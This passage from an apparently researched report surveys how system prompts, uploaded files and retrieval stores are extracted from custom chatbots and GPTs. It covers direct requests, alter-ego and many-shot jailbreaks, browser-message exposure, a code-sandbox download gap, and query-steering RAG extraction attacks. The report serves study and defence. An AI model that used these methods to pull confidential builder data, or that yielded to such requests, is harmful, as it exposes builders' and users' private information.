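However, inversion misses instructions that rarely affect an answer. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a history assistant that becomes a futurologist when the user types a keyword. Without the keyword, the inverter would recover only the instructions for the history assistant. Their inverter also condensed long prompts, from an average of 433 word-pieces to 204, and they expected it to lose exact details such as worked examples.

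Two later papers differ in how many answers they use. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) likewise assumes that someone seeking a system prompt can collect several answers, as any user of a custom chatbot can. In *PTP* (2026), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues use only one. They train a model to predict the previous word-piece instead of the next, then run it backwards from the answer to a prompt. Many prompts can produce the same answer, so the recovered prompt may be a working substitute for the original. Suhail and colleagues tested the method on small open models such as Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-2 7B, so their results are weak evidence about the long system prompts of current chatbots.

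### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Language models can invent convincing system prompts. An attacker who doesn't have the original therefore makes different requests in separate conversations and checks whether they produce the same text. If they do, the model is less likely to have made it up.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito turned this into a confidence estimate. They collected 16,000 extractions of prompts they knew and trained a small model f to predict how much of the real prompt an extraction contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. For an extraction e:

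confidence(e) = average over orderings π of f(e | π(the other extractions))

Averaging the estimate over different orderings of the other extractions reduces the effect of their order. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest estimate. When the estimate was above 90 per cent, the extraction was right more than nine times in ten on every model in the main comparison except Alpaca-7B, where it was right about eight times in ten.

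Agreement between extractions can also reveal that a prompt has changed. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt in several languages and compared the results with the version that Anthropic's Amanda Askell had posted publicly. The extractions agreed with one another, but all lacked the same three sentences from the posted version and contained one extra. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had updated the prompt after Askell posted it.

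But a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Of the 41 commercial models in Zheng and colleagues' survey, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never named the right one, however the agent asked. The researchers counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts reached a consistency score of 0.7, and by that standard they succeeded on all 41 models. Only Grok, xAI's chatbot, supplied actual prompt text. For 68 per cent of the models, the agent recovered little more than a basic identity and general rules about being helpful and harmless, which a model might produce from its training alone. The agent also reached these models through a service for developers, who normally write their own system prompts, so some models may have had little hidden text to reveal.

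When the original instructions are available, researchers can compare them with the recovered text, but the result depends on the measure. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito count an exact match only if every sentence of the original appears in the recovered text. Their looser test counts a match if the longest sequence of word-pieces that both texts share, in the same order but with gaps allowed, covers at least 90 per cent of the original. Other researchers compare embeddings.

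Suppose the tutor's system prompt has 200 words, mostly about teaching methods, but one ten-word sentence offers a 30 per cent discount to any customer who threatens to leave. An attacker who recovers everything except that sentence has 190 of the 200 words. This 95 per cent overlap passes the looser test, although the attacker has missed the only sentence worth hiding. The two texts would probably also have very similar embeddings, since they share nearly all their content. Another attacker who recovers only the discount sentence has a 5 per cent overlap and fails. Exact match counts both attacks as failures, even though the second exposed the discount.

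A high score can even accompany the opposite meaning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar, identify meetings and summarise them. A supposed reconstruction tells the assistant to refuse all three tasks. It scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which combines the share of the original that the reconstruction covers with the share of the reconstruction that comes from the original. By a simple count, the two texts share 21 word-pieces in order, out of 22 in the original and 28 in the reconstruction:

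2 × (21/22) × (21/28) / (21/22 + 21/28) = 0.84

The reconstruction covers 95 per cent of the original, so it would also pass the 90 per cent test. A second version, with the same task rewritten as labelled fields, scores only 27.

Embedding scores can also be high for poor guesses. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-4 guess Llama-2 Chat's prompts from lists of likely next words, it got none exactly right but still averaged a cosine similarity of 79 out of 100. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting the measure because nearly every method scored highly on it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov prefer it, arguing that someone copying a chatbot needs the overall meaning, not the exact words. That argument is reasonable for the tutoring rules but not for the discount.

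### How well it works on recent models

The clearest recent evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tried to extract prompts they had written themselves from four leading models of late 2025. They compared no defence, a simple refusal instruction, and a long warning that described the attack techniques and how to respond to them. The figures are embedding similarities between the extracted and original prompts, so lower is better for the builder.

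| Model | No defence | Refusal instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The refusal instruction reduced similarity by 6 per cent on average and the detailed warning by 18 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers still got substantial information, because every score stayed above 0.5. The scores alone don't establish this, since two unrelated system prompts might also be somewhat similar, and a score of 0.6 doesn't show whether any particular line leaked. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' random code avoids this ambiguity, because a model either reveals it or doesn't.

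Longer prompts may also help the builder a little. Li and colleagues tried an older attack on 150 prompts, from simple personas of about 100 word-pieces to commercial prompts of over 4,000. The attack scored gradually lower as the prompts grew longer and more structured. Their own method recovers an outline first and then works through it part by part. On average, it reproduced a chatbot's prompts 12.5 per cent more faithfully than earlier methods. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the latest models.

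Individuals also recover prompts from widely used chatbots. In May 2026 The Washington Post reported on Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelander who does this as a hobby. According to in.gr's Greek account of the story, *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), his collection contains 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. One rule bars OpenAI's programming tool Codex from mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. RC Trust, a German research centre that contributed to the story, says OpenAI reportedly added the rule after users noticed that the system kept mentioning goblins. This match with known behaviour makes it plausible that the rule is genuine, but it cannot confirm the thousands of words around it.

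Users can obtain some instructions without attacking the model. In October 2026, Meta reportedly published instructions on its WhatsApp help pages by mistake. Claude Code's instructions are inside the software package that users install, and other people had already read them by taking the package apart. Zheng and colleagues compared their own extraction of one subagent's prompt with that copy and found a similarity of 0.94. Text obtained this way can be exact, but it doesn't show how well the model would have kept it secret.

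### Should the instructions be secret at all?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords and database connection details should therefore never go in it. The entry's Japanese translation, *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, explains that the underlying fault is that the application has stored sensitive data in the wrong place or left the model to decide who may do what. If the tutor's prompt says to show model answers only to staff, a learner may get them by claiming to be staff, even if that instruction is hidden.

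Some companies publish their prompts, including xAI, which has put Grok's on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Zheng and colleagues could therefore compare the prompt they extracted with the original. Users have good reason to want prompts published. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) notes that system prompts strongly influence a chatbot's answers and take precedence over users' requests. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, according to in.gr, xAI removed an instruction telling it not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Users who could not see that instruction could not know that xAI had asked for such a tone.

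Many builders nevertheless want to keep their prompts secret, mostly for commercial reasons. Hui and colleagues examined 7,165 applications on Poe and found that 55 per cent had confidential prompts. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito note that people buy and sell prompts. A large AI company that publishes its prompt still controls its model, but a small builder may have nothing to sell except the prompt.

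OWASP's advice does not address this concern, because a prompt can be worth copying even if it contains no password. Inversion weakens the commercial case for secrecy, since a competitor may be able to build a similar chatbot from the original's ordinary answers. But the reconstruction is likely to lack the details and rarely used rules that took the builder longest to work out, so secrecy still has some commercial value.

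There is also disagreement about whether a leaked prompt helps later attacks. OWASP argues that an attacker can discover many of a chatbot's restrictions just by using it. Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as reconnaissance, because the text reveals which exceptions and tools an attacker might exploit. Li and colleagues propose measuring the difference directly:

adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

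By this measure, prompts extracted with the new method were on average 6 per cent more useful against chatbots than those from earlier methods, and 30.5 per cent more useful against agents that operate phones, websites and computers. Better extraction therefore seems to matter more when the system can take actions.

The training company could publish most of its tutoring rules without much loss, and a competitor could infer many of them anyway. The discount sentence is more sensitive. Inversion would probably miss it, because it doesn't affect the answers to learners' bookkeeping questions, but one successful direct request would reveal it in full. The tutor doesn't need that sentence to teach bookkeeping, so the company can take it out of the prompt.

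## What did tests of deployed custom GPTs find, and by which routes did files leave?

The training company can remove the discount from its tutor's system prompt, but the price sheet behind the discount is still among the tutor's files. Between late 2023 and late 2025, six groups of researchers tried to get such files, or information about them, out of custom GPTs that other people had built. Their success rates for files ranged from 12.7 to 100 per cent. The rates differ mostly because the groups counted different things as a leak. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, so the rates are of historical interest, but many of the leaks came from ordinary web engineering mistakes that other platforms can also make.

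### Six surveys and what they counted

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) published the earliest survey, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, within weeks of the launch. They tested 216 GPTs, 16 from OpenAI and 200 from other builders, with up to three attempts on each, and recovered the system prompts of 210 (97.2 per cent). They also report success with files for every GPT that had them, but only 24 did. Success could also be partial, as in one example where the GPT offered only the first 50 lines of a long file.

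Yu and colleagues then tried GPTs with refusal instructions. They built two that guarded a system prompt and two that guarded a file, and turned the code sandbox on for one GPT in each pair. Four researchers from the team, all experienced in such attacks, had ten attempts at each GPT. All four got the file from both GPTs guarding it, in one to eight attempts. The system prompt was harder to get with the sandbox off. Three researchers failed, and the fourth succeeded on the ninth attempt. The file leaked partly because the instruction only forbade handing over the attachment. When a researcher asked about the GPT's instructions instead, it sometimes treated the file as part of them and printed it. The file was a short set of instructions, so a whole course book might have been harder to extract.

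A much larger survey, *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), obtained file names far more often than file contents. The researchers took the 10,000 GPTs with the most conversations in February 2024 and found 7,706 still open to the public. A direct request produced the system prompts of 6,733. Repeating the request where it had failed added 148, and asking the remaining GPTs in several languages how to build a copy of them added 39, bringing the total to 89.8 per cent. Of the 7,706 GPTs, 2,638 had files. The researchers got file names from 2,322 of these (88 per cent) but contents from only 335 (12.7 per cent). The GPTs often supplied download links as well, but most of the links did not work, which the researchers attributed to unspecified problems in OpenAI's systems.

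In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 1,000 GPTs, chosen largely for risky features such as running code and handling files. They recovered 920 system prompts and counted 412 cases of file leakage (41.2 per cent). They do not say how many of the 1,000 GPTs had files, so the leakage rate among those that did could be anywhere from 41.2 to 100 per cent. Their example of a leak is a list of file names, so the 412 cases may include GPTs that revealed only names.

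The next two surveys looked beyond the chatbot's replies. *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Guan and colleagues, 2025) started from 8,000 popular GPTs, of which 1,331 had files, and recorded the data that OpenAI's servers sent to the user's browser. This data included the full contents of 3,645 files from 618 GPTs, among them a bank's internal audit records. Those 618 were 46 per cent of the GPTs with files, or 54 per cent of the 1,142 that yielded usable data. Shen and colleagues examined the store listings of 651,022 GPTs, the browser messages of 1,466, and the original files of 450.

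In the most recent survey, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tested the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store, which then ran on newer models (GPT-4o or GPT-5). Their percentages imply a small sample of 96 GPTs. A basic request produced 80.2 per cent of the system prompts. They also obtained details of all 24 knowledge files they tried, but these belonged to only five GPTs, and one GPT held 17 of them.

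| Survey | GPTs tested | System prompts recovered | Result for files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 | 97.2% | Some file text or a download from 24 of 24 GPTs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7,706 | 89.8% | Names from 88.0% and contents from 12.7% of 2,638 GPTs |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 | 92.0% | "File leakage" in 41.2%, number with files unknown |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,331 with files | Not measured | Full contents in browser data from 618 GPTs |
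| Shen and colleagues | 450 with files | Not measured | Original files from 284 of 296 GPTs with the sandbox on and 0 of 154 with it off |
| Wu and colleagues | About 96 | 80.2% | Details of 24 files from 5 GPTs |

File names are the easiest to extract. Wu and colleagues observed that builders often mention their files by name in the system prompt, so a leaked prompt can reveal the names too. File contents are harder to extract because the GPT has to print them. Even at 1,000 words per answer, copying the tutor's 72,000-word course book would take 72 answers. Downloading the original file avoids the printing, but the user has to get past whatever controls downloads. Zhang and colleagues' figures of 88 per cent and 12.7 per cent show how much these differences matter, since both come from the same GPTs.

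### Data that the web page did not need

Shen and colleagues identified five routes by which information about files left a custom GPT: the store listing, the message that starts a session, the messages that report a file search, the code sandbox, and the conversation itself. In the first three, OpenAI's servers sent the user's browser more information than the page needed to display.

When a user opens a GPT, the browser and the server exchange structured messages, and the page normally displays only part of what the browser receives. Encryption hides these messages from outsiders, but the user's browser has to decrypt them, and the user can then read them with common web developer tools.

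The store listing revealed the least. Shen and colleagues used data collected in July 2024 by searching the GPT Store for the 10,000 most common English words. For each GPT, the data included the number of files, their types and their internal identifiers. About 155,000 GPTs, or 24 per cent, had files, averaging four each. A competitor could learn from this that the bookkeeping tutor has four documents, but not what they are.

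The message that started a session also included the files' titles and sizes. A title alone can reveal confidential information. If the company had called its price sheet "Discounts for customers who threaten to leave", every learner's browser would have received that title, which reveals that such discounts exist, before the learner typed a question.

The search messages exposed much more, because each one could contain the title and full text of a file. They exposed 55.3 per cent of the files in the GPTs that Shen and colleagues examined, including 89 per cent of .docx Word documents and 51 per cent of PDFs. The messages included a GPT's files in order of size, starting with the smallest, up to a total of about 100,000 word-pieces. Shen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the order in which the platform computed embeddings. It would also fit a design that loads short files whole into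 the context window until they reach a limit.

For the training company, this order would have been unfortunate. Assume four word-pieces for every three words, and files of a type that the search tool could read:

| File | Words | Word-pieces | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price sheet | 6,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Learners' feedback | 15,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Tutors' guide | 27,000 | 36,000 | 64,000 |
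| Course book | 72,000 | 96,000 | 160,000 |

The first three files fit under the limit, so the learner's browser would have received the prices, the named learners' comments and the model answers in full. The course book, which the company sells to these learners, exceeds the limit and would have stayed on the server.

No refusal instruction could have prevented this, because the user did not have to ask for anything. When Shen and colleagues sent GPTs a message containing only a space, they saw no difference between the resulting opening and search messages and those that followed a request for the files. The model might refuse to discuss its files while the platform sent them to the browser. A flag kept the opening message out of the visible conversation, but the user's browser had already received its data.

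Yan and colleagues independently recorded the same kinds of message, and found that file contents arrived during the first exchange of a conversation. They found leaked files in the browser data of only 4 of 130 writing GPTs (3 per cent), compared with 32 to 59 per cent in each of the other seven categories. This gap is hard to explain, because OpenAI's servers are unlikely to have handled writing GPTs differently. The researchers failed to capture data from 189 GPTs, which would account for the gap if most of them were writing GPTs, but they give no breakdown by category.

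This fault is called excessive data exposure, and OWASP ranked it third in its 2019 list of API security risks. It usually arises when developers send a whole record to the browser and rely on the page to show only the parts users should see. Only the platform can fix it, by removing the other parts on the server. Builders could give their files meaningless names, as Shen and colleagues recommend, but that would hide only the titles.

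A platform can run a custom chatbot with files without sending those files to the browser. Shen and colleagues built test bots with the same four story files on two other platforms. On Poe, the bot summarised its files on request, and a source viewer showed their titles and contents, apparently by design. On FlowGPT, the researchers found no file data in the listings, messages or replies, and the bot refused every request. These few tests are weak evidence of how well either platform would resist a determined attacker.

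### A permission with a gap

OpenAI let only a GPT's builder download the original files from the code sandbox, which explains the dead links that puzzled Zhang and colleagues in 2024.

This permission did not cover data derived from a file. Anything a program in the sandbox wrote out counted as new output, which any user could download. A user who could not download the file could therefore have the GPT derive something equivalent from it and download that.

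To close such a gap, the platform has to distinguish output that reproduces a file from output that only uses it, or else keep the file out of the sandbox. Blocking all downloads from the sandbox would prevent users from collecting the charts and tables they asked for. Blocking everything derived from a builder's file would prevent the tutor from reporting the average discount to a manager, since that number is derived from the price sheet.

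Shen and colleagues tested the gap on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with files. The code option was on in 296 of them, and 284 of those (96 per cent) leaked files. The researchers downloaded 1,177 of the 1,266 files in these 296 GPTs. The option was off in the other 154 GPTs, and none of their 587 files leaked this way.

Chance cannot explain a contrast this large. With 284 leaks in 296 GPTs, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 93 to 98 per cent. With no leaks in 154, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9 per cent, because

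(1 − 0.019)^154 ≈ 0.05

and a run of 154 GPTs without a leak would then happen about one time in 20. In this case there is also a structural reason to expect zero. Without a sandbox, the GPT has nowhere to open the original file and no means of producing a new one from it.

From the store listings, Shen and colleagues estimate that about 80,000 GPTs, holding almost 389,000 files, were open to this attack. The estimate needs some caution because the listings show the code option on in 54 per cent of GPTs with files, but it was on in 66 per cent of the 450 they tested. A random sample of that size should be closer to the listings' figure. Some GPTs may have changed between the two measurements, or the sample may not have been entirely random. Neither would much change the contrast between 96 per cent and zero.

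The attack failed on 12 GPTs that had the sandbox on. Six had a fault that stopped them from producing a download link for any file, even one the user had supplied. The other six had refusal instructions that Shen and colleagues later drew on for their own tests. The search messages still exposed contents of the files those instructions were meant to protect, because the messages did not depend on whether the model agreed to a request.

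Six successes also don't show how often such instructions work, since some of the 284 GPTs that leaked may have had one too. Yu and colleagues had already extracted system prompts and files that contained instructions not to share them. In 2023 they had also downloaded derived versions of files from all 14 GPTs that had both files and the sandbox. A gap very like the one Shen and colleagues described was therefore open from the product's first weeks.

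Su and colleagues found a different weakness in the sandbox. In early 2024, OpenAI kept different users' sandboxes separate, but the GPTs that one user opened during the same period shared a sandbox. After opening several GPTs in turn, the researchers could see all of their files from the last one. An attacker could therefore get around one GPT's refusal instruction by reading its files through a GPT with weaker protection, including one the attacker had built for the purpose.

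Wu and colleagues noticed in 2025 that files users uploaded during a conversation went into the same folder as the builder's files, so for a program running in the sandbox, a learner's homework and the tutors' guide were in the same place.

With the sandbox off, GPTs could still reveal the text of their files in conversation. Yu and colleagues extracted file text from all ten GPTs in their survey that had files but no sandbox. In their test with refusal instructions, the four researchers needed an average of 4.75 attempts to get the file without the sandbox and 3.25 with it.

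### Lists of files that may not exist

Chatbots can invent lists of files, just as they can invent system prompts. For example, a model could produce the title *Bookkeeping Basics.pdf* for a bookkeeping tutor without having seen any file, because it is a likely title.

Shen and colleagues asked the GPTs for their files and compared the titles in the replies with the real ones. They took the real titles from the opening and search messages sent by OpenAI's servers, which gave each file's identifier and title. They checked that the two kinds of message agreed and treated the result as the ground truth.

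Replies were more accurate with the sandbox on (0.842 over 4,515 files) than with it off (0.654 over 2,005 files). Precision, roughly the share of reported titles that were real, fell from 0.879 to 0.676 without the sandbox. Some GPTs listed only a few of their files, and others made files up. The sandbox probably helps because the model can run a program that reads the folder's contents. Without the sandbox, the model has only its context window to rely on and may guess to fill the gaps.

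Most of the other surveys had no such check on file names. Zhang and colleagues copied three GPTs and compared the copies' answers with the originals'. This tested the recovered system prompts but not the file names, so some of the 88 per cent may be invented. Wu and colleagues rebuilt some GPTs from extracted material, attacked the copies and compared the results with what they had put in. The comparison shows that their requests can return accurate information, but not that every reply from the original GPTs was accurate.

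This doubt applies most to the conversation results of Yan and colleagues. They sent each GPT one request in plain language and one written as a computer command, and counted a leak unless the reply contained a refusal or said there were no files. By this test, 813 GPTs leaked in response to plain language and 885 in response to commands. A GPT that invented four documents would have counted as leaking four files. Commands may have produced more leaks because they got past more refusals, but some of the extra leaks could also be invented, since a model can imitate a command's output without running it.

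Yan and colleagues checked 20 GPTs by hand and found mismatches between the files listed in conversation and those in the browser data. One GPT listed ten files, but its browser data contained only five. The GPT may have invented the others, or the size limit that Shen and colleagues found may have kept the five largest files out of the browser data. The 618 GPTs whose file contents appeared in the browser data are stronger evidence, because that text came from the server, not the model.

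The same uncertainty gives a builder a little protection against a casual user, who cannot check the chatbot's answers against the real files. A competitor who extracts a list of the tutor's files cannot be sure that the price sheet on the list exists. This protection ends once the competitor has the file itself or reads its title in a message from the server.

### What OpenAI changed and what later tests cover

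In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that a direct query to OpenAI's servers returned the names and sizes of a GPT's files, along with the design of its connections to outside services. They informed OpenAI, and direct queries stopped returning this information before they published. Later evidence suggests the fix was partial. The July 2024 listings contained no file names, but a session-opening message that Shen and colleagues reproduce, timestamped December 2024, includes both names and sizes.

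OpenAI's first known step against leaks through the sandbox was to warn builders. Zhang and colleagues report that on 28 January 2024 it put a notice on the page where builders create GPTs, saying that users could download files when the code option was on. They saw use of the option fall slightly and guessed that builders were protecting their files. But the option was still on in most of the GPTs with files that Shen and colleagues examined, so many builders had missed the warning, needed the sandbox or didn't mind the risk.

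Shen and colleagues reported all their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them. Their paper does not describe a fix for the sandbox permission or the messages.

Builders seem to have improved their own defences. Every week from March to August 2024, Zhang and colleagues requested the system prompts of the 500 most popular GPTs, and their success rate was more than 10 per cent below February's. Of the 196 GPTs that appeared in all 21 weekly samples, 110 revealed their system prompt every time, 12 never did, and 36 did at first but later stopped. Changes to OpenAI's models could explain some of this, but they would have affected all the GPTs at once.

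Wu and colleagues used almost the same basic request in 2025, and it still worked on 80.2 per cent of top-ranked GPTs. On the GPTs that resisted it, some well-known techniques from 2023, such as giving the model an unrestricted alter ego, failed completely. Another technique, which fills the message with many examples of a compliant assistant, succeeded on 84.2 per cent of them. Training had apparently made the models better at recognising old attacks, but not much better at protecting confidential information.

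Wu and colleagues also added protective text to rebuilt GPTs and attacked them again. None of 13 attack methods recovered a system prompt, and the success rate for details of custom tools and files fell from 100 to 7.4 per cent. When the request arrived through another application that ChatGPT could read, the rate was 22.2 per cent. However, they consulted a list of common attacks when writing the protective text, and they did not let an attacker adapt to it. They present the text as a proof of concept. A defence can fare very differently against people who keep changing the request, as the four practised attackers of 2023 did.

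The survey by Wu and colleagues is only a partial retest of the earlier ones. They asked GPTs for details of their files in conversation, but did not try to download the originals or inspect the browser's messages. Their results therefore do not show whether the sandbox permission still had its gap in late 2025, or whether OpenAI's servers were still sending file contents that the page did not need.

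A builder whose GPT is still running can check the messages without an attack by opening the GPT from an ordinary second account and reading what the browser receives. If the GPT never has to calculate or draw anything, the builder can switch off the sandbox instead of testing it. Users then can't reach the original files through the sandbox, whether or not OpenAI has fixed the permission.

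## Can a knowledge base be rebuilt from the answers alone?

If the training company switches off the code sandbox, the tutor can still search its files. Each question puts at most five of the 400 passages into the context window, and a learner who gets the tutor to include them in its answers can collect them. The learner could rebuild most of a store this small in a few hundred questions, though a large store would take far more.

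A passage new to the attacker leaks only if the search returns it and the model then repeats it or restates its substance. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes the usual method. The attacker registers as an ordinary user and sends messages that combine text on a topic, for the search to match, with an instruction to repeat whatever the search found.

The instruction to copy passages can interfere with the search that finds them. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, found that a long instruction reduced the variety of passages the search returned, possibly because it made up so much of each message that the messages' embeddings became similar. With no instruction, the search returned more varied passages, but the model copied few of them. A short, clear instruction worked best. In many current products, the model writes the search query itself, so the instruction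 need not reach the search and the attacker may not face this trade-off.

### The first experiments

Zeng and colleagues built one store from 200,000 doctor-patient conversations and another from 500,000 e-mails by employees of the energy company Enron. The search returned two items per message, and Llama-2 chat models or GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. They tested each store with 250 messages containing random pieces of web text. GPT-3.5 Turbo copied at least 20 word-pieces from the store in 115 answers about the medical conversations and 116 about the e-mails. When the messages asked about particular diseases instead, the number for the medical store rose to 183. In a similar test on the e-mails, Llama-2 13B output 256 pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers.

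Zeng and colleagues describe the success rate as near 50 per cent, but this is the share of messages that succeeded, not the share of the store that was recovered. The 250 random messages produced 106 different excerpts from the medical conversations, or about one for every 1,900 conversations in the store.

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models on 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles. They used 230 old quiz questions that had little to do with the articles, but this hardly mattered because the search always returned its closest matches, even when none were good. The answers scored from 46 to 99 out of 100 against the retrieved text on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word order. The highest score came from one of the largest models, Qwen1.5 72B. For four models, the researchers also compared versions with and without training to follow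 instructions. The trained versions scored 66 points higher on average, so this training, which makes chatbots useful, also makes it easier to extract the text they retrieve.

The same request failed on custom GPTs, which refused or returned nothing. The researchers then extracted the GPTs' system prompts, learned from them how the platform's search tool worked, and used this knowledge to ask for the tool's output. All 25 GPTs they tried leaked text from their files, 17 on the first question and the rest on the second, at an average of about 750 words per question.

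Qi, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a store they could rebuild with 100 questions that the GPTs had generated. They recovered 41.7 per cent of a 77,000-word Harry Potter novel from one GPT, and 3.2 per cent of 1,569,000 words of Wikipedia articles from another. They got more words from the second GPT, roughly 50,000 compared with 32,000, but the percentage was much lower because the text was about 20 times as long. The model may also have memorised parts of the novel during training, whereas the articles were too recent for that.

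Developers have since replaced all these models. Later experiments, described below, found the same weakness in newer models such as GPT-4o, which is now old too. In Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' test, the newest models mostly kept their code secret, but they never had to use it in an answer, whereas the tutor must use its passages.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that each question returned five of the tutor's 400 passages at random. A given passage would then have a 395 in 400 chance of being left out each time. After q questions, the expected share of the store that the search has returned at least once is:

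coverage = 1 − (1 − 5/400)^q

This gives the attacker about 63 per cent of the passages after 80 questions and 95 per cent after 240. If no passage came back twice, 80 questions would be enough to get all 400. With random searches, the expected number of missing passages falls below one only after about 476 questions, because most late questions return passages the attacker already has.

The formula assumes that the model repeats everything the search returns. If it repeats each passage only half the time, 5/400 becomes 2.5/400, and coverage falls to 39 per cent after 80 questions and 78 per cent after 240. A refusal instruction that works half the time would therefore only slow this attacker down, unless the platform limits the number of questions or detects the pattern.

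Real searches are not random, because passages on common subjects match many questions and others rarely reach the top five. Suppose that four of the five results always come from the same 100 passages and the fifth comes from the remaining 300. After 80 questions, the attacker has 96 per cent of those 100 passages but only 23 per cent of the other 300, or 42 per cent overall. After 240 questions, the total is 66 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for random searches.

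The experiments by Zeng and colleagues show this kind of repetition. Their 250 random messages retrieved 500 results from each store, but these included only 331 different medical conversations and 452 different e-mails. If the results had been drawn at random from stores of that size, there would have been almost no repeats.

An attacker who knows something about the store can extract its contents faster than one who asks random questions. A learner who has bought the course book can skip its 240 passages and target the other files. The price sheet has only 20 passages, so four well-chosen questions could in principle return all of it. The book's table of contents suggests a question for every chapter, and those questions should also match the model answers in the tutors' guide.

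Builders can change the number of passages retrieved per question, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this affects leakage. Zeng and colleagues found that going from one passage to four added little leakage, and suggested that the model was copying only part of one passage. A later attack on the same Llama-2 model and medical data, described below, recovered more as the number rose to nine. Qi, Zhang and colleagues recovered more from a few long passages than from many short ones when the total amount of retrieved text was the same.

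### Letting each answer suggest the next question

Later attacks use each answer to choose the next question. RAG-Thief, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, stores every passage it recovers. It then has a language model guess the text that might come just before or after one of them, and uses that guess as the next search. If the tutor reveals the middle of a worked example, the guessed continuation should match the passage containing the end. At regular intervals the program tries an unrelated subject so that it doesn't stay in one chapter. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) instead scores topics by their relevance and uses the scores to steer away from parts of the store it has already explored.

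Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, go further by estimating how much of the store concerns each topic. Their program takes keywords from the recovered text, groups those with similar embeddings, and treats the size of each group as an estimate of its topic's share. It picks one topic with a large share and others as far from it as possible, and has a language model draft a question on each. It then scores the drafts:

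score = w × (1 − J)

Here w is the estimated share of the store on the draft's topics. J is the draft's greatest overlap with any earlier question, which is the number of topics the two share divided by the number of distinct topics across both. Suppose a draft about deposits has a w of 0.4 but a J of 0.8, because the attacker has already asked about deposits. It scores 0.08. A draft about depreciation with a w of 0.2 and a J of 0.25 scores 0.15, so the program asks about depreciation next.

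Lyu and colleagues tested this on the medical conversations, the Enron e-mails and a set of invented financial documents. They sent 250 questions per test, and the search returned three passages for each, so no attack could recover more than 750 passages. The table gives the number of different passages recovered from the medical store when the attacker had no particular target.

| Model answering | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG | ALDEN |
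|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 220 | 419 | 594 |
| Qwen2 72B | 326 | 458 | 649 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 378 | 475 | 688 |

ALDEN's best result, 688 passages, is 92 per cent of the maximum. But if the store held the whole collection of 200,000 conversations, that would be only about a third of 1 per cent of it. ALDEN did better when it searched for personal data, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Between 62 and 92 per cent of its questions to the medical store produced at least one such detail, compared with 86 to 93 per cent for the e-mails and over 99 per cent for the financial documents. Writing 250 questions with a commercial model cost about two cents, and at the reported speed a full run would take less than two hours.

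Giving the program the true distribution of topics improved these results only slightly, so its own estimate was apparently good enough. Both parts of the method contributed. In a search for personal data in the medical store with Llama-2, choosing varied topics alone recovered 450 passages, estimating the topics' shares alone recovered 461, and doing both recovered 574.

Lyu and colleagues report some puzzling numbers. When they include repeats, their counts of leaked passages reach 1,714, more than twice the 750 that the search could have returned, and they don't explain why. In a further test, they list Amazon's Chronos-T5 among the models that leaked passages, though it forecasts series of numbers and does not hold conversations. The comparison between attacks may still be sound, but the exact counts need an independent check.

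*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) generates questions without a language model. It takes a recovered passage and replaces some of its word-pieces until the embedding is far enough from everything seen so far. It calculates the embeddings with its own model, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the chatbot uses. Each passage yields several versions, some close to the original and some further away. With a fixed number of questions, the attack recovered up to 96.9 per cent of a knowledge base, and needed up to 6.77 times fewer questions than earlier methods to recover half.

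A share that high depends on the size of the store. With k passages per question and N passages in the store, no attack can recover more than:

maximum share = q × k / N

The maximum is less than 0.4 per cent for ALDEN's medical test (250 × 3 / 200,000), but it reaches 100 per cent for the tutor at 80 questions. Many custom chatbots have only a few files, which are much easier to extract in full than the large collections in most of these experiments.

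### Questions that look harmless

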